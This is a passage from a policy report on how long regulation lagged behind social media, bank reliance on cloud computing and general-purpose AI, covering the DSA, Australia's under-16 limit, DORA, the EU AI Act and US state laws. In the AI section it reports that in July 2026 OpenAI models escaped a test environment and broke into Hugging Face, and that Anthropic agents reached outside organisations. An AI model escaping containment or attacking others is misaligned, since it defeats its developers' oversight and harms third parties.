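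The Commission opened its first formal investigation under the act, into X (formerly Twitter), in December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million for selling "verified" badges in a misleading way, keeping a poor public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers.

Britain took longer to write its law. The government set out its plans in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The regulator, Ofcom, then had to write detailed codes. Duties on illegal content became enforceable on 17 March 2025, and duties to protect children on 25 July 2025, more than six years after the plans appeared. Parliament had earlier voted, in 2017, to require age checks on pornography sites, but ministers never brought the rule into force and dropped it in 2019. Ofcom issued its first fine under the new act in October 2025, fining the message board 4chan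 £20,000 for ignoring a request for information.

Regulators began by enforcing duties to report, answer questions and be transparent, where a breach is easier to prove. None of these first penalties punished a company for leaving a particular harmful post online.

| Law | Adopted | Main duties apply | First penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Network Enforcement Act | June 2017 | January 2018 | July 2019 (Facebook, €2 million) | mostly replaced by EU law |
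| EU Digital Services Act | October 2022 | August 2023 for the largest platforms; February 2024 for the rest | December 2025 (X, €120 million) | applies in full |
| UK Online Safety Act | October 2023 | March and July 2025 | October 2025 (4chan, £20,000) | in force; a ban for under-16s planned for 2027 |
| Australian minimum age | November 2024 | December 2025 | none by early November 2026 | in force; court challenge undecided |

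### Australia: a rule in force and a rule that works

Australia's parliament passed its age limit on 29 November 2024, eight days after the government introduced the bill. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. In the regulator's view, the law covered ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube.

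In a BMJ study led by the University of Newcastle in New South Wales, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed teenagers just before the law began to apply and again about three months later. Over 85 per cent of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the week before the second survey. Most of these users still had their own accounts. A third of them had met no age check, and the most common check was a question about their age. Up to a fifth used a fake account, but only 2 or 3 per cent hid their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or similar tool.

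The researchers recruited 436 people aged 12 to 16, of whom 408 answered both surveys. To test whether the law had changed social media use, they compared participants just under 16, whom the law covers, with those just over. The two groups should otherwise be alike in most ways, so a sudden difference in use at 16 would suggest that the law had an effect. The researchers found no clear difference. But only 87 participants were close enough to 16 for the main comparison of daily use, and the margin of error ran from a fall of 92 percentage points to a rise of 83, so the result cannot rule out even a large effect.

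In a simple before-and-after comparison, daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15, barely changed among younger children, and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 or over. This is consistent with a modest effect on the group closest to the limit. However, participants reported their own use, and two-thirds of them lived in New South Wales. Sixteen is the age at which many Australians can start learning to drive or leave school, which might change their habits regardless of the law. The study provides good evidence that platforms had not kept most children out, but only weak evidence about how much the law reduced use.

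The regulator's own evaluation, which followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents, according to Internet Retailing, had similar findings. In eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell by about a fifth, from 52.4 per cent before the law applied to 42.1 per cent three months later. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18 per cent said it had guessed their age wrongly. The share of parents who were unaware that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23 to 33 per cent.

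Over 80 per cent of the children were still using a restricted platform, but this figure overstates how often companies broke the law, because the limit applies to accounts and a child may lawfully watch some videos without one. Account ownership is the better test of compliance, while time spent on the platforms is closer to what the government wanted to change. Reuters reported in *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* (2026) that the regulator found no fall in how often children used social media.

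Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, replied that platforms had closed millions of accounts and that the government had never expected complete compliance. He compared the age limit to the minimum drinking age, which some teenagers also evade. The regulator argues that the law is meant to change culture as well as close accounts. There is some early evidence of this change, as the share of children who agreed that most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent. Louise Holly, a researcher at the University of Geneva quoted in Medical Independent's *Do social media bans work*, blamed the platforms, because the law was written to change their conduct, not children's habits.

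### Tightening the Australian rule

On 31 March 2026 the regulator said it had significant concerns about Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that some platforms had let children repeat an age test until they passed. The regulator promised to decide its next steps by mid-year. "We do not have a fine-issuing button," the commissioner told senators in eSafety's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. She could not impose the main penalties herself and had to prove systemic failure in court.

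In an earlier case, the regulator ordered Twitter in February 2023 to report on its safety work, and the company did not answer properly. Justice Wheelahan (2026), in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, imposed a penalty of A$650,000 in May 2026, more than three years later. By then the company had admitted the breach.

In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence such as board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). In July the regulator told a Senate inquiry that it was unlikely to win a penalty case without stronger powers to obtain documents (Maguire, 2026, *Australian regulator says weak powers hinder social-media ban cases*). Parliament had therefore brought the rule into force before giving the regulator the powers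 it said it needed to enforce it.

The higher maximum was in force by early November, when the government was still preparing its first lawsuit over the age limit (The Express Tribune). On 25 November Parliament passed a wider law, the Digital Duty of Care, which makes companies responsible for preventing harm on their services (Children of the Digital Age, *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm*, 2026). The regulator plans further surveys, and a formal review of the age limit must begin before December 2027.

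Other governments acted before the results were known. The French National Assembly voted in January 2026 to bar children under 15 from social media, and Britain announced its own plan in June. British experience suggests that stricter checks can work. Barnes and colleagues cite a fall of 30 to 50 per cent in access to pornography sites after Britain required them to check ages, although VPN sales also surged, so some of those visitors were probably just hiding their location.

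### Why it took so long

Lawmakers had trouble establishing how much harm social media did. The harm is harder to trace than that of a car crash, because a teenager's depression may have many causes. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that broad reviews have found only small links between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Most of the studies are correlational, so they cannot easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. A small average effect can also hide serious harm to some children. Australian researchers, writing in Stuff about their 2026 study, report clear risks from heavier use. Susan Sawyer, a professor of adolescent health, told reporters that younger adolescents seemed to suffer much more, and suggested that a lower age limit might be better.

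Part of this uncertainty was an observational lag in Liu's sense. Outside researchers mostly lacked the companies' data on what each user saw and for how long. The Digital Services Act's data-access rules were meant to close that gap, so the penalty for obstructing researchers matters more than it may seem.

Free-speech law slowed legislators further, especially in the United States. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the parts of the Communications Decency Act that restricted indecent material online, leaving Section 230 in place. Federal courts have since blocked several state laws on children's use of social media. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended, partly because critics feared officials would use it against lawful speech. In 2025 Congress passed a much narrower law, which since May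 2026 has required platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, sexual images published without consent.

Similar objections led British ministers to remove their law's duties concerning material that was legal but harmful to adults. In Australia, Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a campaign group, asked the High Court to strike down the age limit. Reddit's lawyer called it a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The government's lawyer answered that the burden was modest because children could still see some content without an account. The judges heard the case on 3 and 4 November 2026 and adjourned without a ruling.

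The companies also lobbied. A Google plan that leaked in 2020 described how to weaken support for the coming EU rules, including by enlisting American officials. Lobbying probably affected what the act contained, but there is little sign of delay in the legislative record. The EU took 22 months to turn the proposal into law, close to its average of 20. Most of the European lag had built up before December 2020, when the companies first had a proposal to lobby against.

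By then people were attached to the platforms. Bilston and colleagues write that many adolescents consider social media critical to their social lives, and Sawyer said it was very hard to take away from children who already had it. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the Australian age limit will work best for children who have not yet started using social media, and that its full effect may take a decade to appear. With an age limit in 2006, far fewer teenagers would have had to give anything up, though hardly anyone then had evidence to justify one.

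### The six dates for social media

Section 230 and the children's privacy law covered online services in general, so the date below for the first binding rule is that of Germany's act, the first major law to put duties specifically on social networks.

| Event | Social media |
|---|---|
| First practical use | 1997 (SixDegrees); February 2004 for Facebook |
| Wide use | about 2008 among American adults; earlier among teenagers |
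| First widely recognised serious harm | November 2007 (reports of Megan Meier's death) |
| First binding rule aimed at the technology | October 2017 (German act in force; main duties from January 2018) |
| Application of a comprehensive regime | February 2024 (EU) |
| First evidence that the regime works | none clear |

The Digital Services Act became fully applicable 20 years after Facebook's launch and 16 years and three months after the news of Megan Meier's death. The United States, where Meier lived and most of the platforms are based, still has no comparable regime.

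## Banks and cloud computing: rules aimed at dependence itself

The closest precedent for regulating dependence on AI is the EU and British rules on how banks rely on outside computing companies. The EU's rules have applied since January 2025, and Britain began to oversee its first providers in July 2026. Both sets of rules require banks to plan for the loss of a supplier and let officials examine the most important suppliers directly, but neither limits how much work a bank may hand over.

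Cloud computing means renting storage and computing power in another company's data centres over the internet. Amazon began selling it in 2006. A bank that rents doesn't have to buy enough computers for its busiest day, and a large provider can usually afford better security than a small bank can. In the early years, nobody kept a consistent count of how many financial firms used the cloud. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the European Union called it "inconceivable to provide financial services without the use of cloud computing services" and similar tools.

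Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. The biggest supplier may be the safest choice for any one bank, but if hundreds of banks choose it, a single fault can stop them all. No bank can fix this risk alone, or even see it clearly, because it doesn't know which suppliers its competitors use.

Regulators noticed the problem about a decade after Amazon launched its cloud service. In December 2017 the European Banking Authority published non-binding recommendations on cloud outsourcing. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, began monitoring reliance on outside suppliers in 2017 and on cloud providers specifically in 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). In April 2019 the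 EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets advised the European Commission to strengthen the rules on computing risks in finance.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in September 2020. European Sources Online records that the Parliament and national governments reached a provisional agreement on 10 May 2022 and signed the law on 14 December. The process took almost 27 months, longer than average for an EU law. The European Union then gave firms two years to prepare, from 16 January 2023 to 17 January 2025.

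DORA covers most kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers and stock exchanges. Each firm must keep a register of all its contracts for computing services, marking those that support a critical or important function. The firm must report on new contracts at least once a year and tell its supervisor in advance about any that will support a critical function. Before signing such a contract, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier for other critical work.

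Firms must also test their systems. Those that supervisors select must hire specialists at least every three years to attack their live systems, including those run by suppliers, as hackers would.

Firms need an exit plan for critical functions. The plan must identify another supplier or a way to bring the work back in-house, and explain how the firm would move its data and services without interrupting its business. The firm must test the plan "sufficiently", though the law doesn't require a full trial move. Its contract must also require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. These requirements resemble Collingridge's advice to keep several options open.

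Legislators considered going further and imposing strict caps on reliance. According to the preamble, they decided such caps were not appropriate "at this stage" because they wanted to balance financial stability against firms' freedom to choose their suppliers.

### What supervisors can demand from providers

The three European authorities can designate a supplier as critical. They consider how many important firms use it, for what functions, and how hard it would be to replace. They needed the firms' registers to assess this, so the first designations came ten months after DORA began to apply. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) announced them on 18 November 2025 in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*. The list had 19 companies. It included data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms,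 as well as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft (TLT, *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*).

One of the three authorities takes the lead for each designated provider. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes to security, contract terms or subcontracting. A provider that withholds information or resists an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, a total of less than two days' turnover.

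This penalty does not apply to a provider that rejects a recommendation. The provider has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal, and the authority can publicly name a provider whose explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. They must first consider whether this would disrupt the banks' business, and give the banks time to carry out their exit plans. These requirements make the power harder to use the more heavily banks depend on the provider.

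Most of the large cloud providers are American. DORA requires a designated foreign provider to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months to keep its financial customers. European officials can inspect its premises abroad only if the company consents and the foreign government does not object. In *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report doubts about how much control these rules give regulators.

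### Britain's critical third parties

Britain took a similar route after leaving the EU. In 2021 the Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few providers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight. Parliament created the legal powers in 2023, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025. But the rules bind only companies that the Treasury has designated, and for more than 18 months it designated none.

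In *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, the UK government announced the first four critical third parties on 10 July 2026: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority began overseeing them three days later. Providers must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

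| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Official call for new rules | April 2019 | 2021 |
| Law adopted | December 2022 | June 2023 |
| Rules take effect | 17 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 |
| First providers designated | 18 November 2025 (19 companies) | 13 July 2026 (4 companies) |
| Main power over a provider's conduct | recommendations | binding rules |

British regulators can make and enforce rules for the providers themselves, a more direct power than EU regulators have. British oversight covers only services to the financial sector. In both systems, banks remain responsible for their own suppliers.

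### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, four weeks before the EU's designations, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world. Two automated processes that maintained a database's internet address interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other software could not find the database. Engineers fixed this in about three hours, but the fault had spread to other services, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

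The website Downdetector received more than 17 million reports of problems, involving over 3,500 companies. In Britain, customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble using their accounts. Such damage is hard to measure, and the analytics company CyberCube's estimate of insured losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million. Afterwards, the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked why the Treasury had not yet designated Amazon, which the Treasury did almost nine months later.

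An exit plan would have been little use that day, because moving a bank's systems to another provider can take months or years. Programmers have to rewrite software that relies on the first provider's tools. Exit plans are for slower problems, such as a supplier going bankrupt or raising its prices. To survive a sudden outage, a bank needs a backup that is already running. DORA also requires contingency measures, but the bank has to decide how much to spend on them.

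### Whether banks could leave

The best figures on how easily banks can leave a supplier come from the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. Hogan Lovells' *ECB warns of the risks of increased reliance on outsourcing* summarises the ECB's analysis of contracts with outside suppliers for critical functions. Banks could not bring the work back in-house for about 20 per cent of these contracts, and could not replace the supplier for about 5 per cent. More than 10 per cent of the contracts broke the relevant rules. ECB (2025) put non-compliance with the European Banking Authority's guidelines at 9.9 per cent in the 2024 data, down two percentage points.

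These figures date from before DORA applied, so they can't show its effect. They also come from registers that the banks fill in themselves, and a bank that thinks it could replace a supplier may never have tried. Even 5 per cent could be serious if it includes a service that payments depend on.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers from computer systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. TSB had prepared for years, and the old supplier was still working normally, but many customers lost access to their accounts. The bank did not return to normal until December, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. Although TSB was not leaving a cloud provider, its experience suggests that a written plan is weak evidence that a bank can switch safely.

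The ECB's July 2025 guide to cloud outsourcing covers exit strategies but is not legally binding (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes final guide on outsourcing cloud services*, 2025). In November 2026 the ECB's annual review still found weaknesses in cyber security and computing at 92 per cent of lenders (Walker, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, 2026). That figure may partly reflect closer inspection, but it gives little reason to think that banks have solved the problem.

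DORA has had a clearer effect on what officials know, shortening what Liu calls the observational lag. Supervisors now have registers that show which firms share a supplier, and standard reports of incidents. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* reports an ECB analysis of DORA data on major incidents from the start of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. About one in five cyber incidents affecting euro area banks began with an outside supplier. Most major incidents had limited effects, and none had threatened the banking system.

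The ECB still found that a few non-EU companies provided much of the banks' outsourced computing, and knowing about this concentration does not reduce it. Other laws may make it easier for banks to leave these providers. The EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers switch since September 2025, and will ban switching charges from January 2027. In October 2026 the Commission was also preparing to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under its competition rules for the largest digital companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*.

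### Reliance on AI models

DORA's duties on banks are broad enough to cover AI models, although it does not name them. A bank that pays for online access to a model is buying a computing service. If the model supports a critical function, the bank needs an exit plan for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the EU's 19 designated providers, so regulators do not yet oversee them directly. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. DORA lets a company apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months.

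Britain's Treasury Committee recommended in early 2026 that the Treasury designate AI providers as well as cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The first four designations included no specialist AI developer, although Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models.

Financial authorities had already warned about this kind of reliance. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications that financial firms used, and the three most common model suppliers made up 44 per cent of all those named. In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee warned that if many firms relied on a few AI suppliers and could not switch quickly, the failure of those suppliers could disrupt them all at once. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally,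 raised similar concerns in October 2025 and urged authorities to monitor these risks better.

In 2026 regulators also worried about attackers using AI. That summer, the EU authorities issued a joint statement about cyber attacks made easier by advanced models (Cyprus Mail, *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector*, 2026). By October, American and European regulators were asking banks about their AI agents, their use of Chinese-built models and their plans for recovering from an attack (Constantin, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, 2026).

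The two concerns can conflict. The ECB noted in November that the largest technology suppliers may get early access to the most advanced AI models and use them to protect their customers. Relying more on one of these companies might therefore make a bank safer from hackers while leaving the banking system more exposed to that company's failure.

### The six dates for cloud computing in finance

The date for wide use is approximate, and the listed harm is disruption to several financial firms at once. DORA also covers other computing services, but reliance on cloud providers was one of the main reasons for it.

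| Event | Cloud computing in finance |
|---|---|
| First practical use | 2006 (Amazon's commercial services) |
| Wide use | late 2010s |
| First widely recognised serious harm | October 2025 (Amazon outage); no failure of the whole system so far |
| First binding rule aimed at the technology | January 2023 (DORA in force; duties from January 2025) |
| Application of a comprehensive regime | January 2025 (EU) |
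| First evidence that the regime works | none clear |

DORA began to apply almost 19 years after Amazon launched its cloud service and about seven years after regulators' first warnings. That was nine months before the Amazon outage, but several years after banks started to depend on the cloud.

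## General-purpose AI: the record from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China had binding rules for such services less than nine months later. The European Union's duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and the EU gained the power to enforce them after 44 months. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The best-known kind is the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and powers ChatGPT and its competitors.

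### Choosing a starting date

ChatGPT's release is a natural starting point for measuring the lags because it introduced most people to the technology. Starting from June 2020, when OpenAI first offered software developers access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, would add almost two and a half years to every lag. The lags would be shorter if measured from wide use. In February 2024, 23 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used ChatGPT, which is close to the wide-use threshold of a quarter.

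| Start of the lag | To China's measures (August 2023) | To EU duties on models (August 2025) | To EU enforcement powers (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers get access to GPT-3 (June 2020) | 38 months | 62 months | 74 months |
| ChatGPT's release (November 2022) | 8½ months | 32 months | 44 months |
| Wide use in the United States (February 2024) | rules came 6 months earlier | 18 months | 30 months |

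The last row compares American users with Chinese and European laws, so it is only a rough guide. A writer worried about AI systems escaping human control might instead measure the lag from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company. The EU's duties took effect almost a year before that attack, and its enforcement powers followed a few days after it.

### China's interim measures

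The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. It adopted the final text, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 23 May, issued it on 10 July with the approval of six other government bodies, and brought it into force on 15 August. China could move this fast because agencies wrote the rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The figure of eight and a half months is therefore closer to the time an American agency takes to make a rule than to the time a legislature needs to pass a new statute.

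China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, in translation) deal mainly with what chatbots produce. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", use lawful training data, try to prevent discrimination and label generated images and video. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register its algorithm with the authorities.

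The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model and uses it internally is exempt.

ChatGPT was not officially available in China. The technology company Baidu opened its own chatbot, Ernie, to the general public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect, so regulation did not lag behind Ernie's public launch. Baidu had been testing Ernie with invited users since March, so its wait to open the chatbot to everyone was partly a regulatory delay.

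### How the EU AI Act came to cover chatbots

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The act would regulate AI according to how people used it. It would ban a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It would put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, which in the final version include sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling the safety of critical infrastructure. Chatbots would have to tell users that they were not human, and most other software would face no new duties.

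Large language models did not fit this plan, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. For this reason, Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, treat the act as an example of the pacing problem. Legislators could add rules for the models only because negotiations were still open. Reuel and Undheim think that if the models had become popular after the act became law, it might have been largely ineffective at regulating them.

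National governments had seen part of the problem before ChatGPT. The negotiating position they adopted in the Council of the EU six days after its release already included provisions on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023, and that December the two sides agreed on a text with a full chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Sources Online, they signed the act on 13 June 2024, and the EU published it on 12 July. The act took almost 38 months from proposal to signature, nearly twice the EU average of 20.

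### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its first eight prohibitions applied only from February 2025 and its chapter on general-purpose models only from 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training material.

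Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because of "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and autonomous models that people cannot control. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change this threshold as technology develops, according to the act's text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, so Reuel and Undheim were mistaken when they complained that legislators had left no way to update it.

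Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these developers to test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect their models against theft and tampering. They may follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Most large developers have signed it, although Meta has not.

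Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The extra time matters less than it would for cars or aircraft, because developers replace their leading models within months.

### From duties to enforcement

For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce these duties, and its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, held technical discussions with developers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, order its recall, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching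 that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI.

The office is small for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission asked for 38 more enforcement staff, but those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

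A test arrived before the powers did. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents from Anthropic, another American developer, also reached outside organisations that summer. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself.)

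On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

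It is unclear whether the act covers what happened. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of models that escape during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the act's reach. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research and development before it puts them on the market, so a company could argue that its duties had not yet begun. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if developers had no duties before release. This is the kind of uncertainty Bennett Moses found with frozen embryos, and a court may have to settle it.

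### The 2026 amendment

The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to apply a year later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing both.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal, records that Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before companies would have had to comply with the original rules. A European Parliament briefing, *AI Act* (2025, since updated), dates the adoption to 29 May, which may refer to the political agreement that negotiators reached that month.

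The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, 60 months after ChatGPT's release. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, 68 months after the release.

One stated reason was that technical standards were missing. The act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, and standards turn this into specifications that engineers can follow. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the regulation attributes higher compliance costs to both delays.

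The postponement also gives companies more time to put exempt systems into use. Under the amended act, a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but other systems may never have to.

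Critics disagree about whether the extra time was useful. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the duties on high-risk systems excessive and the changes to them mostly cosmetic. On that view, the EU has only gained time, and companies are waiting for rules that legislators should have rewritten.

The same amendment also showed that the EU can add a rule quickly. From 2 December 2026, it banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The amendment took less than eight months from proposal to signature, about a fifth of the time the original act needed.

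### American states and the federal government

California was the first American state to pass a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers.

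New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028, more than five years after ChatGPT's release.

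In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026.

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rejects any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used existing export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the United States now licenses models in practice.

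Officials with broad existing powers can evidently act within days. But developers cannot look up in advance what they must do to avoid an export order, and the public cannot check whether officials treat all developers alike. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release details of the framework, according to The Information.

### Britain's missing act

Britain has no act dedicated to AI. In March 2023 the government asked regulators to apply general principles under the powers they already had. Later that year it founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models but cannot force a developer to change one.

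On 30 November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated AI bill, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first.

### Safety duties and dependence

The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the three state laws mainly concern the model's safety and its developer's conduct. None of them limits how much customers may rely on a model, so a developer can comply fully even if its customers can no longer manage without the model.

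A few provisions come closer to addressing dependence. The EU lists "disruptions of critical sectors" among the systemic risks that developers have to consider, but the customer decides whether to stop maintaining an alternative. The act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that a human supervisor can interrupt them and stay alert to the danger of trusting them too much, though interrupting a system is of limited use if nothing else can take over the work. It also mentions backup plans as one way to make such systems robust. These rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

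China's measures require providers to prevent children from relying too heavily on chatbots or becoming addicted to them. They also require providers to keep the service stable and continuous, which makes chatbots safer to depend on but doesn't limit how much users depend on them. The exit plans required by DORA come closer to limiting dependence, but they apply only to finance.

### Fast by the standards of law, slow by those of AI

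AI law came quickly compared with most of the earlier cases. The EU's duties for AI models began to apply about a year and a half after AI reached wide use. Its full rules for social media came about 16 years after social media reached wide use, and American design standards for cars came about 48 years after cars did.

Some of this speed was luck, because the EU already had a half-finished AI bill when ChatGPT appeared. The duties on models applied 51 months after the Commission proposed the bill. If the Commission had made its proposal in December 2022 and the process had taken as long, the duties would have applied in early 2027 and become enforceable in 2028. This estimate is probably pessimistic, since legislators might have moved faster with chatbots already in use, as they did with the amendment.

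The same dates look slow beside the models that companies released.

| Date | Law | Models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act | GPT-3, available to invited developers |
| August 2023 | China's measures apply | GPT-4 (released March 2023) |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| August 2025 | EU duties on models apply | GPT-5 (released five days later) |
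| January 2026 | California's SB 53 applies | Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| August 2026 | EU can enforce its duties on models | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
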